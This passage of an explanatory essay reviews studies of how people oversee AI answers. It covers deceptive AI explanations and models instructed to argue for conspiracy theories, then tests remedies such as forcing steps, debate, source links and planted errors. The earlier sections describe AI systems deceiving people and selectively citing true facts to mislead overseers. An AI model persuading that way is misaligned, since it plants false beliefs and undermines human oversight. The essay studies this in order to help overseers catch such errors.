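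Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but a rise from 9.1% to 70% or more is hard to attribute to chance. The fairest comparison is between the three explanations, which had the same format and described the same system. Most students accepted the system unless their explanation mentioned race and gender. No group saw the system's predictions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the misleading explanations raised trust or merely failed to lower it.

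All three explanations would have passed a common technical check for *fidelity*, which is how often an explanation's rules give the same answer as the model. Their fidelity was between 97.3% and 98.9%, so an overseer who checked one against thousands of past decisions would find that it almost always matched the model. But Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Suppose two factors, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model answers yes when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation is that it answers yes when x₁ ≥ 0. The two agree in every case, but the explanation uses a factor that the model never used.

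#### False labels with reasons attached

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. Half of the verdicts were deceptive, labelling true statements false or false ones true. Some participants saw only these labels, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

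A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. The label accounted for most of the change, but the explanation increased the label's effect by more than 40% in both cases.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect the limits of the rating scale. If someone already leans towards the truth, the scale leaves less room for an honest explanation to move their rating than for a deceptive one.

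People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were not protected from a deceptive explanation, and believed the headline slightly more after one. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking, which measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind, made no significant difference either.

Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the label. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), the published version of the study, again reports that people find logically invalid explanations less credible. Bad logic gave readers only limited protection, since invalid explanations were not significantly less effective at making people doubt true headlines.

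The explanations were better than GPT-3 usually produced at the time, because the researchers generated several for each statement, ranked them automatically and kept good ones. This is a mild form of the selection described earlier. At least one of the trivia labels is also doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, the statement that an aircraft's black box is black is labelled true and the explanation that the box is bright orange is labelled deceptive, but real flight recorders are bright orange. The results for headlines don't depend on that item.

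#### Trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, report that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers. Each of 205 participants saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had explanations that defended them.

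After each rating, participants gave their main reason for trusting or distrusting the result. In about 65% of cases they named the explanation, and in those cases average trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge instead, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, average trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

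Counting only people who named the explanation as the reason for their rating makes a small gap between right and wrong answers more likely. Someone who recognises an error from their own knowledge will often give that knowledge as the reason, so the comparison leaves out their low rating. The result still matters for overseers because it suggests that people who have only the explanation to judge by can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found much the same with ordinary explanations, which their readers rated equally well for right and wrong answers.

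That similarity raises the question of whether the persuasive wording had any effect in Fan and colleagues' experiment. The main comparison cannot answer this because no condition paired the wrong answers with plain explanations, or with none. It shows how much people trusted wrong answers, but not how much of that trust came from the wording. The researchers did compare different styles, and an expert-like, neutral tone did better than flattery or emotional appeals.

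On easy questions, people's average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The results also varied by subject.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
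| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

People may find a false step in a logical argument more easily than a false fact about the body. A medical professional might recognize the false fact, but the researchers recruited participants from a university and an online platform and did not test professionals.

The experiment measured participants' trust but not their decisions, because they never had to give their own answers. Fan and colleagues also removed the explanations that a language model had rated least trustworthy, so participants saw a somewhat better selection than the generator produced. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than most overseers would meet, which may have had the opposite effect on trust. Participants' trust fell slightly during the session, from about 4.9 to 4.5, and fell further after runs of answers they had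 distrusted.

### Accuracy instructions and corrections

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether language models can promote false beliefs as easily as they correct them. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

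Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models that were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
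|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the models raised belief about as much as they lowered it. The largest changes were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. But participants rated the misleading model's arguments higher (4.11 out of 5, versus 3.84) and trusted AI more after those conversations.

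The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against the theories almost unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, it argued for the theory with weaker arguments, and belief rose by nearly 8 points instead of nearly 12. Very roughly, the weaker arguments account for four points of the seven-point reduction, and the model's failure to argue for the theory accounts for the other three.

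GPT-5.2 needed no such instruction. When the researchers told it to argue for the theories, it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14.0 points. The other three newer models mostly complied, so this kind of resistance depends on developers' choices. All four models now have more capable successors.

Belief also rose when the model used mostly accurate facts, increasing by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations with standard GPT-4o. A model can select true facts that support one side and leave out those that support the other. An overseer who checks each statement separately may find nothing false, as with the misleading X-ray explanations in Kayser and colleagues' study.

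Corrections more than reversed the increase in belief. After the misleading conversations in the first experiment, participants learned that the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and also ended below its starting level.

The participants received these corrections within minutes, much sooner than most overseers learn of their mistakes, and from a source that knew which claims were false. They had also started out undecided, and they were judging public controversies in conversation rather than a technical answer supported by a few sentences.

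The accuracy instruction has a similar limit. It can help only if the person running the model wants accuracy, so it doesn't protect against a deceiver who controls the instructions. It also doesn't help much when the model is mistaken. A model told to be truthful can withhold a claim it rates as false, as GPT-4o apparently did with many conspiracy claims, but it will still defend a wrong diagnosis that it rates as right.

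## What helps overseers catch wrong answers

Overseers seldom control how developers train a model or choose its explanations, but a hospital or software company can change what its overseers see and when they see it. Most of the remedies researchers have tested help people reject more wrong answers, but many also make them reject more right ones.

The formula for team accuracy, p·a + (1 − p)·r, shows when that exchange pays. Suppose a remedy raises error recovery, r, by G points and lowers a, the acceptance of right answers, by L points. Team accuracy then rises only if (1 − p)·G is greater than p·L, which means

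p < G / (G + L).

If a remedy raises overseers' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI is wrong but lowers it by 10 points when the AI is right, it improves their overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. A hospital whose AI is right more often than that may still accept lower overall accuracy to catch more serious errors.

### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step at the moment of decision that stops people from accepting an answer by reflex. Doctors use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, people chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it with the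 estimated reduction in carbohydrate and the flavour match. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time because it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing step |
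|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one. Those averages imply that the steps lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. With a gain of 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and a loss of about 5 when it was right, the steps would stop improving average accuracy once the AI was right about 79% of the time.

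The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not favor judging first over the other two. It also does not show that any of the steps beats showing the AI's prediction alone, because everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation.

People who trusted their version of the system more, or said they would like to use it often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs that reduced overreliance most got the least favourable ratings. Average trust and liking differed only slightly between the forcing designs and the others, and the differences were not significant, though people did find the forcing designs more complex. A company that chose between the two kinds by user survey would probably pick the one that reduces overreliance less.

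The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both parts of the swap right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others. The second increase was not statistically significant. Both groups improved about equally at choosing which ingredient to remove.

Later results are weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the tasks had planted errors. Before judging the draft, people had to identify the plan's assumptions, predict what would happen if a step changed, do both, or do neither. Those who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than those who predicted the effects of changes. But neither exercise,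 alone or combined, differed significantly from doing neither. People again misjudged what helped, rating predicting changes as more helpful. Even the ranking is uncertain, because identifying assumptions gave the highest accuracy in the raw results but the lowest in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

Having overseers make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer isn't enough by itself to stop wrong answers from misleading them. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw no heat maps changed about a third of their correct first grades towards the AI's wrong ones.

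### Fixing the order of information

Forensic scientists developed a stricter version of judging first, called *linear sequential unmasking*. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, 2015) proposes that examiners study the evidence from the crime scene before they see anything from a suspect. They record their findings and how confident they are, and the procedure limits how far they can later revise what they recorded.

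A linear approach is meant to prevent circular reasoning. An examiner who has just studied a suspect's fingerprint may find its features in a smudged print from the scene because the examiner is looking for them. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI moved towards a linear approach partly because investigators had found such reasoning behind its false identification of a man named Mayfield.

An expanded version covers other kinds of expert evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing.

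The evidence that bias affects forensic decisions is much stronger than the evidence that showing examiners information in a fixed order helps. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) reports that the order of relevant information affects decisions. That makes a fixed order sensible, but it doesn't show how many errors a fixed order prevents in a working laboratory. Costa Rica's forensic service piloted ordered disclosure among its document examiners, but it combined this with training and blind tests, so the pilot cannot show what the ordering contributed. According to a US Department of Justice article about the pilot, very few laboratories have successfully introduced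 significant measures against bias.

A radiologist following the same order would read the film, record a finding, see the AI's answer and finally read its explanation. Even if the radiologist later gives in to the AI, the hospital can compare the AI's answer with the first finding, which was made independently. This requires the radiologist to read every film in full. An engineer reviewing a coding agent's change cannot write the change themselves first, but could write down what it should do and which cases might break it before reading the agent's description.

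### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources let readers check an answer against text the model did not write. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links without an explanation helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links raised their accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. On average, then, people do better without the explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time.

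Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link, and only 45 clicked at least one every time they could. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also took about twice as long over each question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who checks. In a smaller study by the same researchers, where people thought aloud as they worked, participants opened sources more often (63.8% of the time, against 25.8%).

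The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but not all sources cited by language models are. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Links to pages that don't support the answer could therefore mislead people, especially if nobody opens them. Kim and colleagues suggest putting sources above the explanation to encourage people to look at them.

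They also suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions in an explanation. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. In a fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people most often cited a contradiction as their reason for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation. But highlighting contradictions only helps if the model makes visible mistakes, and training on human approval can make those rarer, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

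### Warnings and marked uncertainty

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of making people more cautious. The 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. For another, red and pink highlights marked words the model had assigned a low probability. A third group got the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

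The results below are for LSAT questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Form of advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer out both helped people resist bad advice, but people in those groups also followed less of the good advice. On the LSAT questions, these drops could be due to chance. With the bean jars, leaving the answer out raised the share of people who completely resisted bad advice from 15% to 43%, and lowered the share who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Both changes were statistically significant.

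Based on the LSAT figures, highlighting would improve average accuracy only if the AI were right less than 56% of the time. The true cutoff is lower, because people who reject bad advice often keep a wrong answer of their own. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

The reminder did best, although it was the same sentence every time and so did not show which advice was wrong. Any benefit must have come from making people read more carefully. On the bean jars, it did not significantly improve the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a constant reminder, as hospital staff do with constant alarms. Four questions are also a narrow basis for choosing between designs.

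Highlighting may have failed partly because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model can assign a low probability to a word in a correct sentence because a synonym would fit equally well, and it can assign high probabilities to all the words in a false sentence. The probabilities that Cohen and colleagues displayed for whole answers may be easier to use, though their experiment could not separate the effect of that display from the effect of the puzzles that came with it.

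People's confidence was also misleading. On the LSAT questions, it rose more across all four groups after people wrongly followed or ignored the AI than after they made a good decision. Feeling surer after consulting an AI is therefore little reason for overseers to skip a second check.

### Arguments for both sides

An explanation normally defends one answer. Si and colleagues tested two alternatives on 80 people, who judged whether claims written to fool readers were true. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, another saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fourth saw ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

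| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People followed convincing wrong explanations and did worse with them than with no help. Passages and two-sided arguments removed that harm, but people still did only slightly better on the same claims than the 50% expected from guessing.

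Overall, people were about as accurate with the passages (73%) as with the explanation (74%), but they took 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.01 with the explanation. Passages improve on explanations, by the break-even formula, if the AI is right less than 70% of the time, and two-sided arguments improve on them if it is right less than 60% of the time. People given both the passages and the explanation took longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim, and were not significantly more accurate than people given either alone.

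In these comparisons, people given passages or two-sided arguments never saw which answer ChatGPT favoured, so some of the protection may have come from hiding that answer rather than from what they read. Overseers usually know the AI's answer, because they have to approve it. Each group also had only 16 people.

When ChatGPT had to argue both sides, it sometimes failed to argue the false one, so its two arguments agreed. People treated that agreement as a sign of the right answer. A more persuasive model might remove this clue by arguing well for either side.

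### Debates and AI critics

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and each can attack the other's claims. Supporters hope that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and a judge can ask it questions. An overseer who discusses an answer with the model that produced it is in much the same position as that judge.

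Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, as part of a larger study of 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

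Judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92 judges) after it. With a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% (39 of 80). The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Its final score was nine points higher, but a simple test puts the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at about 0.24. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects false beliefs than that it works better than a single adviser.

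Majority voting improved judges' accuracy more than group discussion did. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among judges who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Judges who discussed the debate in a group were no more accurate afterwards (63.0% before, 62.2% after). A hospital could use votes for its hardest cases, but would have to pay several people to read each case.

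Earlier results were mixed. In their review, Carro and colleagues report that short debates failed to help judges in the first experiments, but debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many of the human judges' errors in consultancies occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Both comparisons overstate debate's advantage if advisers in real use are right much more than half the time.

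In debates, the judge also knows that one of the two stated answers is right, a great advantage that overseers lack. If a radiologist's AI says pneumonia and its opponent says heart failure, the correct diagnosis could still be a blood clot, which neither would mention.

An AI critic has the simpler job of looking for faults in another model's output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code, but that they also invent problems. Even a good critic can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 code changes are faulty, and the critic flags 80% of the faulty changes and 20% of the sound ones. It will flag 4 faulty changes and 19 sound ones, so about five in six warnings will be wrong. The reviewer then has 23 changes to study closely instead of 100, but may stop reading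 the warnings because so many are false.

### Planting known errors

To find out whether any of these remedies works for its own overseers, an organisation can plant errors in the work they review and count how many they catch. This avoids waiting for real errors to come to light, which can take months. *Surveying Practicing Firearms Examiners*, from the American forensic statistics centre CSAFE, describes a similar practice at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which slips test cases into normal casework so that examiners don't know they are being tested. Its firearms examiners received 51 of these test cases between 2015 and 2021.

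A team that reviews AI-written code could start with faulty changes that it once approved and later had to fix. These changes are better than invented faults because they come with the coding agent's own description. If an engineer breaks a sound change and keeps its old description, reviewers may catch the fault from a mismatch between the description and the code that real errors wouldn't have. The faults should pass the automatic tests, since reviewers are there to catch what the tests miss.

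The software would then randomly assign each change to one of two conditions. In the first, the reviewer sees the code and test results but not the agent's description, which is equivalent to prediction only. In the second, the reviewer also sees the description. To test a remedy, the team could add a third condition in which the agent must supply a runnable test for each claim in its description. Whatever the reviewer decides, the system must block every planted fault from being merged and tell the reviewer about it afterwards.

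The main score is error recovery, so a reviewer should get credit only for both rejecting a faulty change and identifying or fixing the fault. The team should also record how many sound changes reviewers approve, since a reviewer who rejects everything would never approve a faulty change. Reviewers' satisfaction can't replace either score, because in several experiments the aid people preferred was not the one that helped them most.

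To have an 80% chance of telling 50% recovery from 25% at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.25² ≈ 55

judgements of planted errors, or 110 for two conditions. If each reviewer judges five planted errors per condition and the correlation between those judgements is 0.1, the number grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 77. Sixteen engineers would provide 80.

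To avoid making reviewers suspicious, the team might plant an error in only one of every 20 changes. The 160 planted errors across both conditions would then require 3,200 reviews, which would take 16 engineers 20 weeks if each reviewed ten changes a week. A small team could share a test with others or accept detecting only very large differences.

### Time, fatigue and lasting effects

The most obvious objection to forcing steps is the time they take. For the radiologist in the earlier example, who reads 200 films a week with an AI that is right 95% of the time, a 30-second wait on every film would add up to 100 minutes a week. At the rates in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the radiologist would correct about two more of the AI's ten errors but lose nine or ten right answers. Online volunteers' judgements of meals are a poor guide to X-rays, but the example shows why a hospital might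 reserve forcing steps for doubtful films. To do that, it would need a way to identify them, such as well-calibrated probabilities from the model.

The extra time is easier to justify when people spend more of it on wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links without an explanation added about 11 seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, probably because some readers stopped to resolve a conflict between the answer and the source.

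Fatigue is harder to assess because most of these experiments ended before it could set in. Buçinca and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes and Bo and colleagues' in under ten. Ghosh and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, and people with forcing steps did not report a significantly higher mental load than people without them. After a thousand films, someone who must record a first judgement every time may start entering "normal" without looking, and none of these studies ran long enough to test that.

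Short online tasks can also make a remedy look less effective than it is. Volunteers have little at stake and often know little about the subject, while a professional who opens a source may see immediately that it doesn't support the answer. People who use a system for months could also learn which of its claims need checking. This is one reason to study repeated use directly, as *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) does.

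To find out whether a remedy lasts, the software team would have to keep planting errors after the first 20 weeks and keep having some changes reviewed without the remedy. Suppose reviewers corrected 50% of the errors with the remedy and 25% without it at the start. Six months later, the team should compare the gap between the two rates with the original 25 points. If the rates had fallen to 40% and 15%, the gap would be unchanged, and reviewers might be busier or the new errors harder. If both rates were 30%, the remedy would have stopped working. Each check needs 55 to 80 judgements per condition, and the team would need to repeat it for each new version of the agent, which will make different mistakes and describe them differently.

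The team should also watch how reviewers use the remedy. If reviewers run fewer of the supplied tests each month, or approve changes seconds after opening them, the remedy is probably losing its effect, even if the recovery rate hasn't dropped yet. The strongest evidence would come from real errors rather than planted ones. If the remedy works, a smaller share of the changes approved with it should need repair later, and that should still be true a year after the team introduced it.
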